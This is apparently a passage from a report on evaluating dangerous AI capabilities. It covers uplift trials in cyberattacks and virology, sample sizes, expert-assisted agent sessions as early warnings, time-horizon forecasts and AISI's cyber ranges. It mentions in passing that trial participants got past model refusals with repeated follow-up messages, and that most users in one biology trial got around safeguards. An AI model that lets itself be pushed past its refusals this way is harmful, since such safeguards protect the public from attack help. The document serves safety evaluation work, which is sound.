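The largest cyber example here is a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND to measure how much AI helps non-expert attackers. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants in several skill tiers. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half of the participants had AI tools, and the control groups had none. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

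RAND arranged the challenges into three end-to-end attack chains. AI's effect on completing a chain was mostly not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, in which AI gives people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, without making them better at every later step. A steered session would probably not show this effect, because the expert already has the basic skills.

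Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. They are also hard to interpret because they cover only people who finished, and random assignment no longer guarantees that the finishers in the two groups are alike. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, but slowly, the figures would understate the time it saved everyone else.

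Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those, or about one AI user in five, needed three or more follow-up messages to get past them. That is realistic for measuring how much a released product helps novices, but it is a flaw when the trial is used to support an inability claim, which is supposed to hold without the safeguards that cause the refusals.

### The same challenges with an agent

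Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, returned to the same challenges a few months later with Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Both novices and technical users who had chatbots and eight hours had failed to solve the harder ones. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only to work around programs that had stopped responding.

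That help resembles what the agent needs at step 4 of the ten-step task, where the login program is waiting for input. Giving it requires watching the screen but no hacking skill. If the rules had forbidden even this, some of the successes might have been recorded as failures.

The follow-up used newer models than the trial, and its agent could run commands itself, while the trial's participants had used chatbots. The follow-up therefore can't show how much of the change came from the model and how much from the tool. It also had no novices. RAND's researchers took their place, and they knew that the challenges had solutions. In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target, so not every run started from the same point.

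Even so, the follow-up overturns the practical conclusion a reader might have drawn from the trial. RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, four months after it ended, and agents available in April could already solve everything in it. The trial's findings were probably accurate for chatbots from 2025, but a developer who cited them in June as evidence that novices can't carry out such attacks would have been wrong.

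Sperisen and colleagues see this as a reason to stop relying on challenges without active defenders, and to add defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Adding defenders would make both expert-steered sessions and controlled uplift trials harder to repeat, because the results would also depend on the defenders' skill.

### How many participants a trial needs

A trial can miss a large effect if it has too few participants. Let *p₁* be the success rate without the model and *p₂* the rate with it. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

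*n* = 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

The constant 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: a 5% chance of a false alarm when the model makes no difference, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the trial's power).

Suppose the model raises success from an invented baseline of 20% to 38%, an 18-point gain like the one among RAND's novices. Then *n* = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.2356) / 0.0324, or about 96 people per group. For a rise from 20% to 25%, *n* = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090. The gain is less than a third as large, but the trial has to be more than 11 times as big because the formula divides by the square of the gain. The one-point gain in the earlier example, from 0.5% to 1.5%, would take about 1,550 people per group, even though it means ten more successful attacks.

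Researchers disagree about the conventional thresholds for false alarms and statistical power. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new claims that AI causes an effect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* keeps the usual 5% but recommends at least 95% power, because overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm.

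| Success rate without and with the model | 5% false alarms, 80% power | 5% false alarms, 95% power | 0.5% false alarms, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 38% | 96 per group | 159 | 242 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 | 1,810 | 2,750 |
| 5% and 25% | 47 | 77 | 117 |
| 1% and 5% | 282 | 467 | 712 |

For an inability claim, high statistical power matters more than a strict false-alarm rate. The strict rate suits a scientific paper meant to establish that AI improves people's work.

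Most uplift studies are smaller than either standard requires. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median sample of 110 people. With 55 people in each group and a 20% success rate without AI, a study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 44%. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists nine earlier evaluations of harmful tasks, four of which gave no sample size. The largest of the other five had 100 participants in groups of 25.

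RAND's 157 participants make about 78 people with AI and 78 without. If half were novices, the novice comparison had about 39 people in each group. With the hypothetical 20% baseline, a trial that size has only a 43% chance of detecting an 18-point gain. If it measured a gain of 18 points, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true gains compatible with the data, would run from about −2 to +38 points. That result would not be statistically significant because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes gains almost twice the 20-point limit used earlier, so the result can't support a claim that the model is safe.

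For the same reason, RAND could say little about whether novices gain more than technical participants. If technical participants went from 50% to 55%, confirming the 13-point difference between their gain and the novices' would take about 415 people in each of four groups, or 1,660 in all.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect above a stated size. These can need far fewer people than detecting a small effect. If the true gain is 5 points, a test with about 96 people per group has an 80% chance of showing that the gain is below 20 points. If the true gain were 20 points, the test would have a 5% risk of wrongly showing that it was below 20. Detecting the 5-point gain itself would take 1,090 people per group.

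*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried its protocol on volunteers, concludes that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, and that statistical power and formal hypothesis testing don't make sense for them. One of its reasons is that regulators don't currently use these studies to make a yes-or-no decision. But a developer making an inability claim must decide whether to release the model. For that decision, a detailed description helps explain a result but can't show that the gain stays below a limit.

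### Trials in biology

In biology, the answer depends heavily on what participants have to do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested hands-on work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

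Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the 6.6% they saw without AI, detecting even a doubling would have taken about 320 people per group.

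The partial results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, against 55% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. It also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, while the 36 six-hour sessions described earlier would take 216 hours of expert time.

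A trial can also fail to find an effect for reasons that soon change. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, and Hong and colleagues thought that demonstrations might convey laboratory skills better than text. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 were more accurate. The next model may remove the obstacle if bad advice held the novices back, but a better model would help less if the problem was their lack of laboratory skill.

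On computer-based tasks, AI helped much more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on biology questions and on design and coding problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI, and 47 others with programming experience each worked in one condition. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so it is larger than the ratio of the two percentages.

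In the trial, the best model working alone often beat novices who used AI. On a molecular biology test, it scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. Novices with AI beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, but some participants had found its questions online, which may partly explain that result. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The trial therefore measured how well novices used the models in 2025 and understated what the models could do.

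Safeguards made less difference here than in the RAND trial, as about 90% of the AI users reported little difficulty getting around them. The two studies covered different subjects and used different questions about refusals, so the figures don't contradict each other.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study by Amazon, in which 527 non-experts wrote attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Recruiting them took more than 7,000 invitations. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Another planned once without it, and a third planned once with it.

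The researchers counted uplift as material only if a measure improved significantly, by at least 10% of its scale, both for people writing a plan from scratch and for people revising one. Only the radiological scenario met this standard. Amazon then trained the model further and strengthened its filters, and the new version did not exceed the thresholds.

Requiring both kinds of improvement makes false alarms rare, but it can hide a gain in only one. In the chemical scenario, the model improved some operational parts of existing plans but not the science, so this did not count as material uplift. The researchers also used a strict correction for testing many measures at once, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns can hide real risks. The revision result could instead overstate the model's effect. No group came back on the second day without the model, so any improvement may partly reflect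 another day's work.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with 20 participants that tested whether a new model, Beam, gave novices more help than an existing one, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a virus. One participant's score was far from the rest. The developers acknowledged that individual submissions could substantially affect the averages, but concluded that neither model gave novices material help. A sample this small can't support that conclusion on its own. Even if all 20 people had failed, a true success rate of up to 14% would still have been plausible.

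These four studies measured finished laboratory work, test answers and written plans, and only Hong and colleagues' participants had to do physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, advises against comparing the studies' uplift estimates directly. It recommends separately measuring information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure for each kind of attacker. A lone attacker may gain information but still be unable to do the work, which an organised group can divide among people with the right skills.

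### Which result to believe

When a trial finds no clear uplift but a steered session with the same model succeeds, the trial participants may have used the model badly, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, the trial may have been too small, or the expert may have supplied the decisive idea. The session log can usually help narrow down the explanation. If novices could have given the model the same help, the session deserves more weight; otherwise, the trial's result may be accurate for novices.

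The results can also disagree the other way, with an expert session failing on a difficult attack while a trial shows that novices complete an easy one more often with AI. Both results can be correct, but the trial is better evidence about novices, who gain from explanations that an expert doesn't need, while the session is better evidence about the difficult attack.

| Claim | Better evidence | Reason |
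|---|---|---|
| The model can't do the task by itself | Autonomous runs | Both instruments add people |
| No novice can do the task with the model | A session in which helpers give only help that a novice could give | One success disproves the claim, while a low average in a trial does not confirm it |
| The model gives experts no important gain | Experts working with and without the model for the same time | A session without the second condition has no baseline |
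| The model would not cause many more successful attacks by novices | A trial, using the top of its confidence interval | The claim concerns an average over many people |

An expert told Paskov and colleagues that studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they would use it after a few years of practice. A trial measures current use. An expert-steered session gives a rough idea of use after practice, but only where the expert's contribution is knowing how to use the model, since practice with a chatbot won't turn most people into professional hackers.

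An uplift trial on last year's model is weak evidence against an expert's success with this year's. An expert's failure with an old model is also, to some extent, weak evidence about a new one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, estimating a new model's uplift from its scores, and running new trials only when the estimate passes a threshold. With only a handful of comparable trials, such estimates would be very uncertain. They could also miss the effect of a change of tool, such as the move from chatbots to agents.

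### Using a session to design a trial

A developer that can run both should start with the expert-steered sessions, because they can prevent some of the mistakes that made these trials hard to interpret. Tasks on which both groups score close to zero, like RAND's harder chains, use up participants' time and reveal little about the model. If experts steering the agent can't finish a task, novices almost certainly won't, so the evaluators can save it for a later model. If the agent finishes alone, the remaining question is whether novices can install and start it, which a much shorter study can answer. The most useful tasks for a trial are those the agent can finish with help that some participants might give.

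Evaluators can't learn from expert-steered sessions how often people succeed without the model, which the sample-size formula also requires. They need a fairly large pilot to estimate that rate, because if 4 of 20 participants succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 6% to 44%. Hong and colleagues overestimated the success rate almost threefold despite pilot tests and expert advice.

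The sessions can also show where a trial should start. Suppose help matters only at step 4 of the ten-step task, and 20% of novices get that far without it. In a group of 100, only 20 would reach step 4. Evaluators could start everyone there to test the whole group on it. But this would miss the onboarding gains that RAND found at the beginning of its chains, so some participants should still start at step 1. Scoring every step, as Hong and colleagues did, also gives evaluators more data when few people finish.

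The choice of tools may matter even more. If an expert gets much further with an agent than with a chatbot, a trial that offers only the chatbot will probably understate what novices could do. Evaluators can run three groups: one without AI, one with the chatbot and one with the agent. With 96 people per group, the trial needs 288 participants. Both AI groups should use the same fixed version of the model that the experts used.

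Participants could also get a short guide based on the sessions, to bring them closer to the skill of a future user. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using AI that used no examples from the study. The guide can include general advice such as "check your last conclusion", but not the hint that the login program is waiting, because the trial would then partly measure the guide.

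Choosing tasks this way favours those the model helps with, so the average gain in the trial will be higher than the gain across all possible attacks. RAND recommends concentrating on bottlenecks where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks, which is a good reason to accept the bias. Evaluators should still report how they chose the tasks and include a few picked at random.

After the trial, evaluators can take participants' questions from the transcripts, give them to a newer model, and have experts grade its answers, which takes days and needs no new participants. This can show that the advice has improved, as Rodriguez and colleagues found, but not what a novice would have done with it, so a large improvement is a reason to run the trial again.

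## Using assisted success as a warning of autonomous capability

Success with help can also warn evaluators that an agent may later succeed alone. If an agent reaches the file in the ten-step task after two hints, a later model may reach it with none because it has improved at what the hints prompted the agent to do. A better harness could have the same effect without any change to the model. The claim that the model fails alone would still be true at the time of the session, but the developer would know not to rely on it for long and could start work on safeguards.

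The lead time is the time between a model's first success with expert help and the first success by any model without it. It depends heavily on what the helper supplied. If the helper only made up for a command tool that hid a login prompt, an attacker can fix the tool in an afternoon, and the lead time is close to zero. If the helper found a flaw that the agent could not, the attacker has to wait for a model that can find it, which may take months or years.

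### Setting an alert level and a buffer

An alert level is a test result at which the developer commits to act even though the model still fails alone. For the ten-step task, it might be one success in a set of assisted sessions with no more than two general hints, which prompt the model to be careful and keep trying but tell it nothing about the task. Bits of help would be a poor basis for the rule because that measure doesn't count typed hints.

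| Help that was enough | What could replace the helper | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| A repaired tool, or "keep going" | A small change to the harness | Treats the model as able to do the task alone |
| At most two general hints | A better prompt, a second model or the next release | Starts preparing safeguards and tests every new version |
| One specific hint | A model that notices the obstacle itself | Repeats the session at the next release |
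| An expert doing a step by hand | A much stronger model | Records the step for later sessions |

The number of sessions affects how reliable the alert is. If an agent succeeds with two general hints 30% of the time, three sessions have a 66% chance of setting off the alert, and six have an 88% chance. Requiring two successes out of six would cut that to 58%. One success should probably be enough to set off the alert, since a false alarm only means the developer builds some safeguards early.

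The safety buffer, the gap between the alert level and autonomous success, has to last until the developer has safeguards in place. Suppose the developer runs assisted sessions every three months, takes a month to judge them and needs four months to build the safeguards. In the worst case, a model crosses the alert level just after a round of sessions, so the buffer has to cover all eight months.

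OpenAI gave a broadly similar warning in August 2026, while Astra was still in development. It announced that, given strong preliminary evaluations, it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It confirmed that level the next month, so outsiders got about a month's notice. To give much more notice, an alert based on assisted success would need to come at least one model earlier.

### Estimating the lead time

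The estimate uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Let *k* be how many times longer the tasks are that an agent can finish with expert help, and *D* the time in which the horizon of the best models doubles. Then

lead time ≈ *D* × log₂(*k*)

To measure *k*, evaluators need tasks that they have timed skilled people on. If the agent finishes half of the three-hour tasks alone and half of the 24-hour tasks with an expert, *k* is 8, and autonomous agents need three doublings to catch up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts METR's latest doubling time at about 3.6 months, so autonomous success would follow in about 11 months. If *k* is only 4, autonomous agents need two doublings, which would take about 7 months.

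This also shows how much help the alert has to allow. To cover the eight-month buffer, *k* has to be at least 2^(8/3.6), or about 4.7. If two general hints only double the length of task the agent can finish, an alert set at success with those hints gives 3.6 months' notice, less than half of what the developer needs. The developer would have to set the alert at success with a specific hint instead.

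The formula takes several things for granted:

- Each doubling of task length is equally hard for models.
- The doubling time stays the same.
- METR's tasks, which are mostly software, progress at the same rate as the dangerous task.
- The human completion times are right.
- Autonomous and assisted runs get the same harness, budget and number of tries.
- Progress is steady, without large jumps between models.

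*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested whether each doubling is equally hard by recalculating the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though the formula gives 12 months for both. Evaluators should measure *k* on tasks that take people at least half an hour, or they will overestimate how much warning they will get.

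The doubling time has also changed. In January, METR (2026) put it at 196 days over the whole record and 131 days for models since 2023, down from 165 days before METR updated its tasks. For hacking tasks, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute cut its estimate from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The next two models it tested were well above even the faster trend.

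| Estimate of the doubling time | Lead time, twofold help | Fourfold help | Eightfold help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026: 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2023: 4.3 months | 4.3 | 8.6 | 12.9 |
| AISI, February 2026, hacking tasks: 4.7 months | 4.7 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
| METR, January 2026, whole record: 6.5 months | 6.5 | 12.9 | 19.4 |
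| AISI, November 2025, hacking tasks: 8 months | 8 | 16 | 24 |

An evaluator who found in November 2025 that expert help extended an agent's time horizon on hacking tasks eightfold would have expected two years' notice before agents could do as well alone. Three months later, the same finding would have implied 14 months, because the estimated doubling time had shortened. Evaluators should use the shortest credible doubling time and recalculate whenever a new estimate comes out.

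Errors in the human times matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for people who failed the tasks and for tasks with few human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which keeps the estimate for an eightfold difference between about 10 and 12 months. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but this error largely cancels out if evaluators measure the agent with and without help on the same tasks, using the same human times. If they compare an agent's assisted result with a horizon from someone else's benchmark, the error doesn't cancel and could move the estimate by 4.3 months.

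Horizon estimates for individual models are also imprecise. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The usual error has been about a factor of two in either direction, which lengthens or shortens the lead time by 3.6 months. According to the note, a horizon is not how long an AI can work independently, since models usually finish much faster than people do. An expert who helps with a 24-hour task may therefore be needed for only a few hours.

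Repeated tries can eliminate the lead time. Suppose an agent's odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. If it finishes three-hour tasks half the time, its odds on a 24-hour task are 1 to 8, an 11% chance. An evaluator who runs it once alone and then with help will probably see it fail, then succeed, and will predict a lead time of 11 months. But an attacker who can try ten times has a 69% chance of succeeding today. If the odds instead fall fourfold with each doubling, the chance in ten tries is only 14%. The formula estimates when the agent will succeed alone about as reliably as it now does with help, so it can't replace repeated autonomous runs.

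There is also disagreement about whether the trend describes real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based projections with data from inside companies, including OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At 80% success, the projected task lengths were 33 times longer than those OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. Parts of an attack, such as getting into the next machine, resemble benchmark tasks because they clearly succeed or fail. Choosing targets and judging stolen data are closer to office work, so attackers may have to keep doing that work themselves for longer than the formula implies.

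### The cyber-range series

AISI has run successive models alone on the same ranges, so its results are good for testing such forecasts. The main range was The Last Ones, which has 32 steps.

| Model | Range and token budget | Result without help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | The Last Ones, 10 million | 1.7 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | The Last Ones, 10 million | 9.8 steps on average |
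| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones, 100 million | 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones, 100 million | 22 steps on average, all 32 in 3 of 10 runs |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | All 32 steps in 6 of 10 runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (reported December 2026) | Zero Energy | Solved in 12 of 12 runs |

The first two rows come from *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models released over 18 months. A straight line drawn through those rows in February 2026 would have put the average at 32 steps in early 2030. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the first complete run came around April 2026. The comparison is harsh on the forecast, because one agent will complete a run before the average reaches 32 steps, and Mythos Preview had ten times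 the budget. But the first complete run is the relevant event for a developer concerned about the first successful attack.

Human time gives a fairer test. The best run by any of the seven models covered 22 steps, which AISI estimated at about 6 of the 14 hours that an expert would need for the whole range. Going from 6 hours to 14 is 1.2 doublings, or nearly six months at the 4.7-month rate that AISI was using in February. It took about two. The forecast was wrong by a factor of three, in the direction that leaves the developer unprepared. (In April, AISI put the whole range at 20 hours. With that figure, the forecast would have been further out.)

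AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. The most recent of the seven models completed only 1.2 to 1.4 of its 7 steps on average. Mythos Preview could not finish it in April, but it got stuck in the office-computer part of the range, so AISI could not tell how good it was at attacking the industrial equipment. An expert could have helped the model past that part so that AISI could find out. AISI later reported that a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs. An assisted success in April would have warned of this result, though not long before it happened.

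The warning signs before Zero Energy were weaker. AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, as Constantin reports, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with no intentionally planted route in. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra cut these medians to 15.4 hours and $168. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended and may have made the range somewhat easier. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, still wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

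### Tests with and without help

Few published evaluations test agents on the same tasks with and without help, and even fewer return to those tasks with a later model. OpenAI's small cyber ranges from July 2025 and the five challenges that one agent failed in the William & Mary contest are among the few task sets with both kinds of result. Evaluators could measure the lead time from assisted to autonomous success by running each new model on either set without help until one succeeded. This would require only computing time and a check that solutions hadn't reached the training data in the meantime.

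The closest thing to a measurement of *k* comes from ordinary use. Anthropic compared the length of task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes half the time in different settings. It was about 2 hours on METR's benchmark, about 3.5 hours in data from Anthropic's programming interface, where software usually sends the requests, and about 19 hours for people chatting with Claude (*Anthropic Economic Index*, 2026). The chat figure is 5.4 to 9.5 times the other two, so an eightfold gain from help is at least plausible.

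Those multiples imply a lead time of about 9 to 12 months. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so the estimate puts the first autonomous model with a 19-hour horizon between June and September 2026. METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February 2026, and the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks by November. Autonomous models therefore reached 19 hours somewhere between 4 and 14 months after Sonnet 4.5, which is consistent with the estimate but also with many others.

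The chat figure also mixes help with selection. People can help Claude by splitting a long task into pieces and correcting it as they go, but they also choose what to ask, and they tend to bring long tasks that they expect Claude to manage. If that choice accounts for half of the apparent gain, so that *k* is really 4, the lead time drops to 7.2 months. Giving the agent the same tasks with and without a helper would remove the problem.

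### When the warning comes too late

Models can go from failing a task to solving it alone, without a stage in between where expert help makes the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. METR had already tested Sol by June 2026, and OpenAI announced Astra's results in September. Even if Sol could have solved the range with an expert's help in June, that would have given only about three months' warning. If it couldn't have, there was no assisted success to trigger an alert.

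Forecasters at METR have had the same difficulty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January prediction that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time managed about five. Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after that model, measured about 12 hours. At that pace the horizon was doubling every two months, so help that extended it eightfold would have given six months' warning instead of eleven. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to Cotra's original guess, so part of the jump may have been noise. An alert still has to work in such cases, because a developer can't tell a real jump from noise until another model or two has come out.

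Assisted tests can also give false reassurance if they use the wrong tool or helpers. RAND's trial of novices using chatbots gave little warning that, a few months later, an agent would solve every challenge in a test by Sperisen and colleagues. The alert should therefore be based on tests of skilled helpers with the strongest available agent, even when the claim is about novices. Such tests will sometimes raise false alarms about novices, but agents have brought expert tasks within novices' reach so quickly that these alarms may only be early.

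A larger token budget may replace the helper immediately. In AISI's comparison of the seven models, raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens increased the steps completed by up to 59%, and the person running the agent needed no particular technical skill. At the average rate of improvement since GPT-4o, a 59% gain would have taken nearly five months of new models. An evaluator who tested at 10 million tokens and counted on a five-month lead time could have found that an attacker with more money could already get the same result. AISI's published time horizons for hacking tasks have the same weakness because AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

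A second model can also give the general hints. An agent that needs only those hints can therefore already do the task without a human, so its lead time is zero.

Evaluators can check this before bringing in an expert by giving the agent the largest budget the attacker could afford, letting a second model that sees the whole screen supply the general hints, and running the task at least ten times. If the agent succeeds, the developer can no longer claim that the agent lacks the capability, and an alert is unnecessary. If it fails, the experts start from there, and any help they add is help that software cannot yet supply. The alert should trigger when the agent succeeds with that kind of help. For the agent that can't find the flaw in the second machine, that might mean succeeding after an expert says which program on that machine to examine, without saying what is wrong with it.

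## Judging whether an inability claim rests on adequate elicitation

A developer usually publishes its safety tests in a system card or model report, which comes out with the new model. The person who has to judge it may be a regulator, an auditor or a member of the company's own safety board, and usually can't rerun the tests. They can still check whether the evidence fits the claim. It helps to ask seven questions in this order, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary:

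1. Which claim is the developer making?
2. Who is the threat actor?
3. Do autonomous runs already succeed?
4. Did anyone examine the failures for small obstacles?
5. Who helped the agent, and how much?
6. Were the helpers as skilled as the threat actor?
7. What margin remains?

### Working through the questions

Some claims rest on a comparison with another model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls the model "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developers' wishes). Expert help hardly matters to that argument, because the concern is the model acting alone. A developer who used the same argument about misuse would need more evidence, because two models can look equally weak alone and differ greatly with an expert, as models A and B did in the earlier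 example (83% and 39%).

A report should describe the threat actor in enough detail for a reviewer to judge who could stand in for them in the test. The sample text in *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. A virologist advising the model would therefore know more than anyone in the group. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, also asks evaluators to explain the context of use, such as whether the user asks once or rewords the question hundreds of times.

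If the agent already succeeds alone, most inability claims have failed and expert help is irrelevant. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together with the UK's AISI. On The Last Ones, the 32-step range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, far behind the leading American models' 28.5, but it completed the whole range in one of its ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten similar networks would have a 65% chance of at least one success. This rules out claiming that the model can't attack such a network alone, or that a novice able to start it would fail. CAISI limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker has already entered, so the result doesn't settle whether the model can attack well-defended ones.

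Next, the reviewer looks for the cause of each failure, because the cause can affect the conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. Astra had refused or only partly answered many of the questions. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct to get a cautious upper bound, the score rose to 90%.

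A reviewer could ask for the same adjustment for small obstacles, counting every run that stopped at something the attacker could have cleared in a minute as a success. If nine of ten runs of the ten-step task stopped at the login program's invisible question, the upper bound would be 90%, which overestimates the agent because it never tried steps 5 to 10. But if the inability claim still holds after this adjustment, the developer doesn't need an assisted session. Otherwise, the developer has to repair the test or bring in a helper.

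Partial progress can also show where a helper would make a difference. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes hiding markers in test systems, such as an app with an unusual name on a phone. If an agent working through the phone's browser mentions that name in its reasoning, it has probably got past the browser's limits, even if it never reaches the goal. Irregular credits this progress separately and has experts interpret unclear cases.

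If anyone helped the agent, the reviewer needs to know how many helpers there were, how long they worked, how often they gave each type of help, and how the agent did on the same tasks without help. Describing a helper as a "security expert" is too vague, since that could mean someone who designs encryption and has never broken into a network. The reviewer also needs to know who employed the helpers, and ISED asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest.

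The margin should be the gap between the best result with help and the level the developer considers dangerous, and it has to hold as elicitation improves. STREAM asks developers to predict how much better elicitation might improve a model over the next 3 to 6 months, or 12 to 24 months if they plan to publish its weights. Kimi K3's developer had planned to publish the model's weights within days of CAISI's assessment. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so on 20 flaws on average. That gap might be reassuring if the model ran only on its developer's servers, but it is less reassuring once the weights are public.

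### Which claims need expert help

The minimum evidence needed depends on the limit. If the limit is a 20% success rate, 14 failures in a row are enough, because an agent that succeeds exactly 20% of the time would fail 14 times in a row only 4% of the time. A 1% limit requires 299 failures in a row. The table assumes the 20% limit used earlier, or a gain of 20 percentage points.

| Claim | Expert help | Least evidence that would do |
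|---|---|---|
| The model can't do the task by itself | Irrelevant to the verdict, but useful for finding faults in the test | 14 failed runs with the best harness and a large budget, with a cause for each failure |
| The model can't run automated attacks on thousands of websites | Irrelevant | Hundreds or thousands of failed runs, because the attacker can try that often |
| No novice can do the task with the model | Useful, if helpers give only help that a novice could give | 14 failed autonomous runs, then 14 failed sessions with several helpers |
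| The model would not cause many more successful attacks by novices | Useful for choosing the tasks | An uplift trial whose whole confidence interval is below the limit |
| The model gives experts no important gain | Needed | 14 failed sessions with several experts, or, if some succeed, sessions with and without the model |
| The model is no more useful to skilled attackers than an older one | Needed | Both models on the same tasks, with the same harness and equally skilled helpers |

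The row on experts includes a shortcut, because a model can't raise experts' success rate by more than the rate they reach with it. If they succeed less than 20% of the time with the model, the gain must be under 20 points, and the developer doesn't have to test them without it. A control group is necessary only if some of the assisted sessions succeed.

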